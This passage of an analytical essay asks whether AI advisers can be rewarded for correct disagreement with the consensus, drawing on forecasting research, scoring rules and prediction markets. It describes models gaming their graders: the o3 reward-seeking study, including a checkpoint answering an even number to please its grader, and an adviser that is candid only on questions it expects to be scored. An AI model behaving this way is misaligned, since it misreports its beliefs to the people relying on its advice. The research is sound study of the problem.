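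One reason to doubt this applies to questions about when something will happen. Such a question can resolve "yes" as soon as the event occurs, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and that question cannot resolve "no" before 2030. The earliest results from a set of such questions will therefore overrepresent events that came sooner than people expected. This applies to the questions about the gold medal and the Riemann proof, but not to the tournament's questions about hydrogen or benchmark scores in a given year.

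The tournament's organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the main risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 participants, the comparison could have missed a correlation of about 0.1, but not a strong one. Epoch AI found a similar result in the survey for 2025, where people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

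Long-term views differed widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and domain experts at 3 percent. At least one of these estimates must be far off, but the group that gave it may still have been as accurate as anyone on questions about benchmarks and hydrogen prices.

Waiting until 2100 will hardly settle which group forecast the risk of human extinction better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62 percent and the experts 97 percent. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible would then favor the superforecasters by only 50.7 to 49.3 percent.

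## Whether AI advice that contradicts nearly everyone can be rewarded correctly

A developer cannot get good contrary advice just by rewarding disagreement, because most contrary advice is wrong. The reward has to favor the few pieces of contrary advice that are right, but the developer often finds out which ones they are very late or never.

### Why readers should discount contrary advice

Suppose the consensus is wrong on 2 percent of questions, and an AI adviser is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the consensus is right. Out of 1,000 questions, the consensus is wrong on 20, and the adviser correctly contradicts it on 18 of those. On the other 980, the adviser makes 98 mistakes, each of which contradicts the consensus. So only 18 of the adviser's 116 answers that contradict the consensus, or about 16 percent, are right.

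This share rises steeply as the adviser becomes more reliable:

| Adviser's accuracy | Contrary verdicts that are right, if the consensus is wrong 2 percent of the time | The same, if it is wrong 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 percent | 31 percent |
| 90 percent | 16 percent | 50 percent |
| 95 percent | 28 percent | 68 percent |
| 98 percent | 50 percent | 84 percent |
| 99 percent | 67 percent | 92 percent |
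| 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |

A contrary verdict is more likely right than wrong only if the adviser makes fewer mistakes than the consensus does.

The table assumes that the adviser is just as accurate where the consensus is wrong as elsewhere, which is probably not true of a model that learned from human writing. If the model gets 90 percent of all questions right but only half of those that the consensus gets wrong, just 10 percent of its contrary verdicts are right. If a more cautious adviser also catches half of the consensus errors but contradicts a correct consensus only 1 percent of the time, about half of its contrary verdicts are right.

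A verdict against the consensus can be valuable even if it has only a 16 percent chance of being right, because the estimated chance that the consensus is wrong is then eight times what it was before. A 16 percent chance that the heart drugs were killing patients would have been reason enough to test them.

Only the reader should apply this discount. If training also applies it, the adviser learns to mix the consensus into its answers, and a reader who then discounts those answers counts the consensus twice.

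### What an adviser learns from a mixed reward

Suppose a developer scores a fraction r of the questions by outcome. The rest have no known outcome, so the developer scores them by their squared distance from the consensus probability c. The adviser believes that a claim has probability p, reports x, and cannot tell which kind of question it is answering. Its expected penalty is

r[(x − p)² + p(1 − p)] + (1 − r)(x − c)²

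The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the report. Setting the slope of the rest to zero gives r(x − p) + (1 − r)(x − c) = 0, so the best report is

x = rp + (1 − r)c

If the adviser believes a contrary claim is 70 percent likely, the consensus gives it 5 percent, and the developer scores a tenth of the questions by outcome, the adviser scores best by reporting 11.5 percent. It would report 50 percent or more only if the developer scored at least 69 percent of the questions by outcome.

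In this example, the average penalty is 0.401 for an honest report of 70 percent, 0.059 for the best-scoring report, and 0.063 for repeating the consensus. Training would therefore strongly discourage honesty but barely discourage repeating the consensus.

A reader who knew r and c could work backward from 11.5 percent to the adviser's belief of 70 percent. But this calculation multiplies any error in the reported figure by ten, so if the adviser rounded its answer to 12 percent, the reader would infer a belief of 75 percent. The reader can't do this calculation if the adviser answers only "yes" or "no".

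If the adviser can tell which questions will have a known outcome, it does best to report 70 percent on those and 5 percent on the others. A developer who tested it on resolved questions would find it perfectly candid. If the adviser can only guess which ones will resolve, its own estimate of the chance of resolution replaces r, and the higher that estimate, the more candid it is.

The developer can remove the incentive to misreport beliefs by scoring only questions that have an outcome. If the model believes a claim with probability p, reports x, and has a chance s of being scored, the part of its expected penalty that depends on the report is s(x − p)². This is smallest at x = p for any s above zero, so even a 1 percent chance of being scored makes the honest report the best one, provided the report does not affect that chance. But the training signal also shrinks to 1 percent of its strength,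 and if the chance is zero, every answer gets the same reward.

### Models that learn from real events

Forecasting is the main field in which developers have trained language models on outcomes instead of opinions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. The full training set had 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software.

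On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). The model had scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

Those prices are a kind of consensus, so the study also shows how well the model did when it disagreed with one. The researchers simulated a one-share bet on every question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. The bets cost $433 and made a $52 profit. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market put between 40 and 60 percent, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was highly confident, the bets did no better than chance.

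Outcome-based reward thus made the model useful where the consensus was unsure, but gave it no detectable ability to tell when a confident consensus was wrong. The test could have missed a small ability, because confident markets are rarely wrong and the sample would have included few such cases.

In a follow-up, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions that software had generated from news articles. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than answering 50 percent every time, to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the score only to 0.239, because the forecasts shared most of their error. Training on outcomes could reduce that shared error.

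Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained a model to search for its own evidence. It forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, using only articles published by each date. On later questions with two or more possible answers, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. They also proved that a forecaster's shortfall has two parts. The information gap is what it loses by failing to find relevant evidence, and the reporting gap is what it loses by stating a probability that its evidence doesn't support. An adviser that shifts its stated views toward the consensus has a reporting gap, which outcome-based reward penalizes.

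By this standard, a perfect forecaster makes the best use of every article available when the forecast is made. If every article contains the same mistake about a single event, the best forecast will probably contain it too. Training can help when the same kind of mistake recurs. Economists rarely forecast a recession the year before it comes, but a model trained on the outcomes would at least learn that output falls in about one year in eight.

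A detail of the training algorithm can undo this benefit. In a common method, the model makes several forecasts for the same question, and each earns credit according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The standard version then divides this credit by the spread of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues proved that the division can change the probability at which training aims. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, with a large group of forecasts that lie close together, their formula reduces to

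odds that training aims at = odds that the evidence supports × odds that the model now reports

Suppose the evidence gives a contrary claim a 30 percent chance of being true, and the model reports 5 percent. Training should raise the report toward 30 percent, but the division moves the target to 2.2 percent, and the target falls as the report falls. A claim with more than 50 percent support would drift toward certainty instead. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3 percent of forecasts fell in the top or bottom tenth of the scale with the division, and 7.9 percent without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division hardly affected how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who only counted correct answers would not notice the damage.

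### When the model already knows the answer

Most of this training uses past events because waiting for new ones is slow. This risks leakage, where the model has already seen the outcome in its training text or in a wrongly dated article.

Leakage is especially misleading in tests of contrary advice. For example, a model might repeat the consensus on every question except the 5 percent whose answers it has already seen. If the consensus is wrong on 200 of 10,000 questions, the model will have seen the answers to about ten of those 200. It contradicts the consensus only on those ten, and is right every time. The leak raises its overall accuracy from 98 to 98.1 percent, too small a change to notice easily, but makes the model look infallible when it disagrees with the consensus.

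In their 2025 test, Turtel and colleagues used only forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved. They left out resolved questions whose scheduled closing date was still to come, because early resolution could give away the answer. They also used another AI model to flag articles containing information from after the forecast date. Ye and colleagues started from a model released in July 2025 and trained it only on forecasts dated August 2025 or later, so it could not have memorized the outcomes from its original training text.

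Live training avoids the problem because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live environment where rewards come from events as they happen. It notes that an earlier live system scored the model's reasoning against a rubric instead of waiting for outcomes. A rubric is faster, but it builds its writers' beliefs about good reasoning into the reward.

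A developer could also train a model only on text written before a certain date. A model limited to text from before 1980 could not have read that bacteria cause most ulcers, so its answers would show whether it could reach that conclusion from the evidence available then. No current model can be tested this way. The developer would also have to ask about beliefs that turned out to be correct, or a model that contradicted everything would pass. The model would be weaker because there is less old text, and a modern foreword to an old book could reveal the answer.

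Someone or something also has to record the outcome. *Future-as-Label* used a separate AI model to read later news reports and decide whether each event had happened, and discarded unclear cases. This works for an election, which news outlets report directly. For a question like whether a price cut brought customers back, the reports might only repeat what people in the trade believe.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

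Some questions won't have a clear outcome for decades, if ever. For these, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to do careful work and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

In one experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The typical errors of the first two groups were nearly the same and clearly smaller than the third's. On a measure that used each participant's full range of estimates, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

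The participants did not know where the panel disagreed with them. The panel's median forecast for new cases in India was about 75,000. The group paid to match the panel said about 122,000, and the group paid for accuracy said about 118,000. Both groups apparently gave their own best guess, so the experiment does not show what people do when they know their view is unpopular.

In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model of that situation, a forecaster gives weight α to being close to the truth and weight π to being close to the others' average. The best forecast is a weighted average of the two, which is the mixed-reward formula with r = α/(α + π). Forecasters still report honestly in this model because everyone's information is correct on average, so nobody expects the others to be wrong in a particular direction. A false belief that all the others hold breaks that assumption, and a forecaster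 who knows about it and cares only about the prize will report the false belief.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may ignore information that they expect others to lack, and recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5 percent, but it rises to 95 percent if each person's chance is 0.1 percent. Even someone who found it would have to convince many teammates before the team's median moved much.

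In August 2020 they used the method to compare 13 policies against COVID-19. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters worked separately, and their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. The researchers took this as a sign that the method gives stable results, but two teams with the same mistaken beliefs would also agree. The combined median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021 alone. The forecasters had given a 2020 toll that high about a one-in-four chance, and their ranking of the policies could still be right. But nobody can check most of that ranking, because the country never tried the policies as the questions described them.

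In a survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by 15 percent on average. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes the same method for long-range scenarios and ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters disagree widely on those subjects, so they would often know that the other group held a different view.

### Markets that settle themselves

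Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method that can reward a lone dissenter, at least in theory. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and give their own. After each prediction, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants get a flat fee. Everyone else gets paid for moving the prediction closer to the final one, f:

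payment = f log(new/old) + (1 − f) log((1 − new)/(1 − old))

Suppose the market stands at 5 percent, and a participant with new evidence moves it to 70 percent. If later participants are persuaded and the final prediction is 70 percent, the dissenter gains 1.50 units. If they ignore the evidence and the market ends at 5 percent, the dissenter loses 0.96. The dissenter breaks even if the final prediction is about 30 percent.

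Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium: nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. In their model, everyone starts from the same prior and knows how informative each person's evidence is, so later participants can infer the dissenter's evidence from the move to 70 percent and give it full weight. They also bring their own evidence, which points toward the truth more often than not. A dissenter expects the final prediction to match their own belief on average, even if nobody shared that belief at first.

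Real participants may not give the evidence full weight. Moving from 5 to 70 percent requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 44. If the others attribute most of the disagreement to error and only double the odds in response to the report, the market rises to 9.5 percent and the dissenter loses money. Someone who foresees this will report a probability close to 5 percent.

The proof also assumes that participants' pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. People who learned a trade from the same textbooks don't meet this condition, and AI models are even further from meeting it. A participant can profit by misleading the others unless many independent predictions follow theirs. If each person's evidence points the right way 60 percent of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' bound requires 149 later participants to keep the expected distortion below one percentage point.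 At 80 percent, it requires 21. In one of the earlier experiments, nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, so recruiting 149 independent AI participants may be impossible.

Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments on their method the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is skeptical of a simpler version, an ordinary betting market that pays out at its own final price, and calls it a bubble without fundamental value. One such market correctly predicted the results of 75 percent of a set of scientific replications, but the participants had expected it to pay according to those results. The organizers switched to final prices only because the replications took too long.

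### Advice that nobody tries

An election forecast can be checked against the result even if nobody believes it, but advice can be tested only if someone follows it. People seldom follow advice they believe is wrong, so in the mixed-reward formula r is close to zero for contrary advice, even if it is high for conventional advice. An adviser trained on a record of adopted plans would get accurate feedback on price cuts and almost none on price increases.

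When someone does adopt an unpopular plan, the circumstances are often unusual. Suppose the retailer raises prices only as a last resort, in shops that are already failing:

| | If the shop raises prices | If the shop cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling shops | sales fall 10 percent (observed) | sales would fall 15 percent |
| Healthy shops | sales would grow 10 percent | sales grow 5 percent (observed) |

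Raising prices is 5 points better in both kinds of shop, but it looks 15 points worse in the observed results. An adviser rewarded for predicting these results would learn to expect lower sales from higher prices. Its forecasts would be accurate, but advice based on them would wrongly discourage shops from raising prices.

Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high. They propose asking what would happen if the government imposed a mandate immediately and nothing else changed. Policymakers need the answer to this question, but no one can observe the outcome if the government doesn't impose a mandate.

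### Random choice, pilot trials and early predictions

Choosing some plans at random solves this problem where it is feasible. Srinivasan and colleagues note that markets used for making decisions must give every option some chance of being chosen. For example, the retailer could follow its preferred plan 98 percent of the time and the contrary plan 2 percent of the time. It would score a forecast about the contrary plan only when it tried that plan, and multiply the score by 50. Because 0.02 × 50 = 1, the expected score would equal the ordinary score.

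The multiplication matters because the adviser's report can affect which plan the retailer chooses. An adviser that expected a bad score could otherwise reduce the expected penalty by making the plan less likely to be tried. Multiplying makes the expected score depend only on the forecast's accuracy. However, rare, heavily weighted scores vary a great deal, so training needs many more decisions. The method also requires making some choices at random, which a retailer with hundreds of shops can do with prices every month but a government cannot do when deciding whether to go to war.

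Pilot trials cost less, but small ones are often inconclusive. Suppose the change in sales varies between shops with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the contrary plan is truly 5 points better. A pilot with ten shops on each plan would show a statistically significant gain only about 20 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require 63 shops on each plan.

The small pilot is still worth running if people interpret it correctly. Suppose the contrary plan has a 16 percent chance of being 5 points better than the conventional one and an 84 percent chance of being no different. A significant gain would raise that 16 percent to about 60 percent, while any other result would lower it only to about 13 percent. Evaluators who already doubt the plan may treat the lack of a significant gain as a refutation and wrongly penalize the adviser.

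Early predictions offer another partial check. The contrary plan assumes that customers left because of poor service, so its author might predict that most former customers will complain about waiting times, which a survey could test within weeks. If that result has an 80 percent chance when the idea is right and a 40 percent chance when it is wrong, observing it doubles the odds that the idea is right and raises a 16 percent belief to about 28 percent. Three such results would raise it to about 60 percent if they were independent.

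An adviser should not choose its own early predictions, because it could pick ones that everyone already expects to come true. Those would give it a good record without testing the disputed belief. Its critics could instead choose from the predictions on which the two sides differ most. Even then, an early prediction could come true without settling the dispute. Customers might complain about waiting and still care more about prices. The heart drugs also passed their early test by suppressing the extra heartbeats.

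Faster tests would help too. Clinical trials take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation. A simulation is faster, but it relies on its builders' beliefs. If cardiologists in the 1980s had built one on the assumption that extra heartbeats cause sudden death, it would have predicted that the drugs that suppress those heartbeats save lives.

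### Whether candor carries over to questions nobody checks

Many questions will still have no outcome to check advice against. An AI adviser trained on the questions that do have one might learn to say what it believes on every question. It might instead learn to say whatever earns a reward, which is the truth when there is an outcome to check and the consensus when there isn't.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the second pattern in OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the model's grader preferred a certain coding style and its users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured

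grader gap = how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other parties changed much less. In a separate example, a version from late in training was given a request for a random odd number and a stray note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

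Honesty followed a similar pattern. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's. Højmark and colleagues warn that good behavior of this kind may not carry over to situations without grading.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study summary from Apollo Research, points out that whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves exactly like one pursuing the intended goal. For an adviser, this is the case on every question with a known outcome, so good scores on such questions cannot show which kind of adviser the training has produced, no matter how many the developer adds.

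The experiments covered coding style and honesty about tasks, so they don't show that a model would hide a factual belief to please its grader. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the team replied that the method could also be used to study sycophancy but that they had not explored this much. To test contrary advice, a developer could teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards agreement with experts while its users want the truth, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then answer questions that the developer knows most experts get wrong. A difference in how often they contradicted the experts would show how much their candor depended on the grader.

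Some evidence suggests that good habits learned on one kind of question carry over to others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that models trained on forecasting also became better calibrated on other kinds of tests, and that their long-term predictions became more consistent. But those other tests had answer keys, so they show transfer only between checkable questions. Long-term predictions can also be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

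A developer can't directly measure transfer to uncheckable questions, because that would require knowing the answers. The nearest substitute is to use questions that look uncheckable to the model but whose answers the developer has, such as questions about the results of unpublished trials. The developer would mix these with questions of similar difficulty that clearly have a known outcome. If the model's reports stayed closer to the consensus on the questions that look uncheckable, it would probably be moving those reports toward the consensus. The comparison fails if the model guesses that the developer has the answers, and Højmark and colleagues expect models to become more aware of their situation.

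Candor is also of little use without good judgment. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers that leading AI agents wrote as a test of open-ended work. AI models have improved much faster on tasks that can be checked automatically, so skill may not carry over to open-ended work any more reliably than candor does. The reviewers' verdict is itself an expert opinion, and they might also have rejected a correct paper that contradicted a belief they all held. Reviewers could make their verdicts more informative by listing the errors they can demonstrate, such as a faulty calculation, separately from the conclusions they merely doubt.
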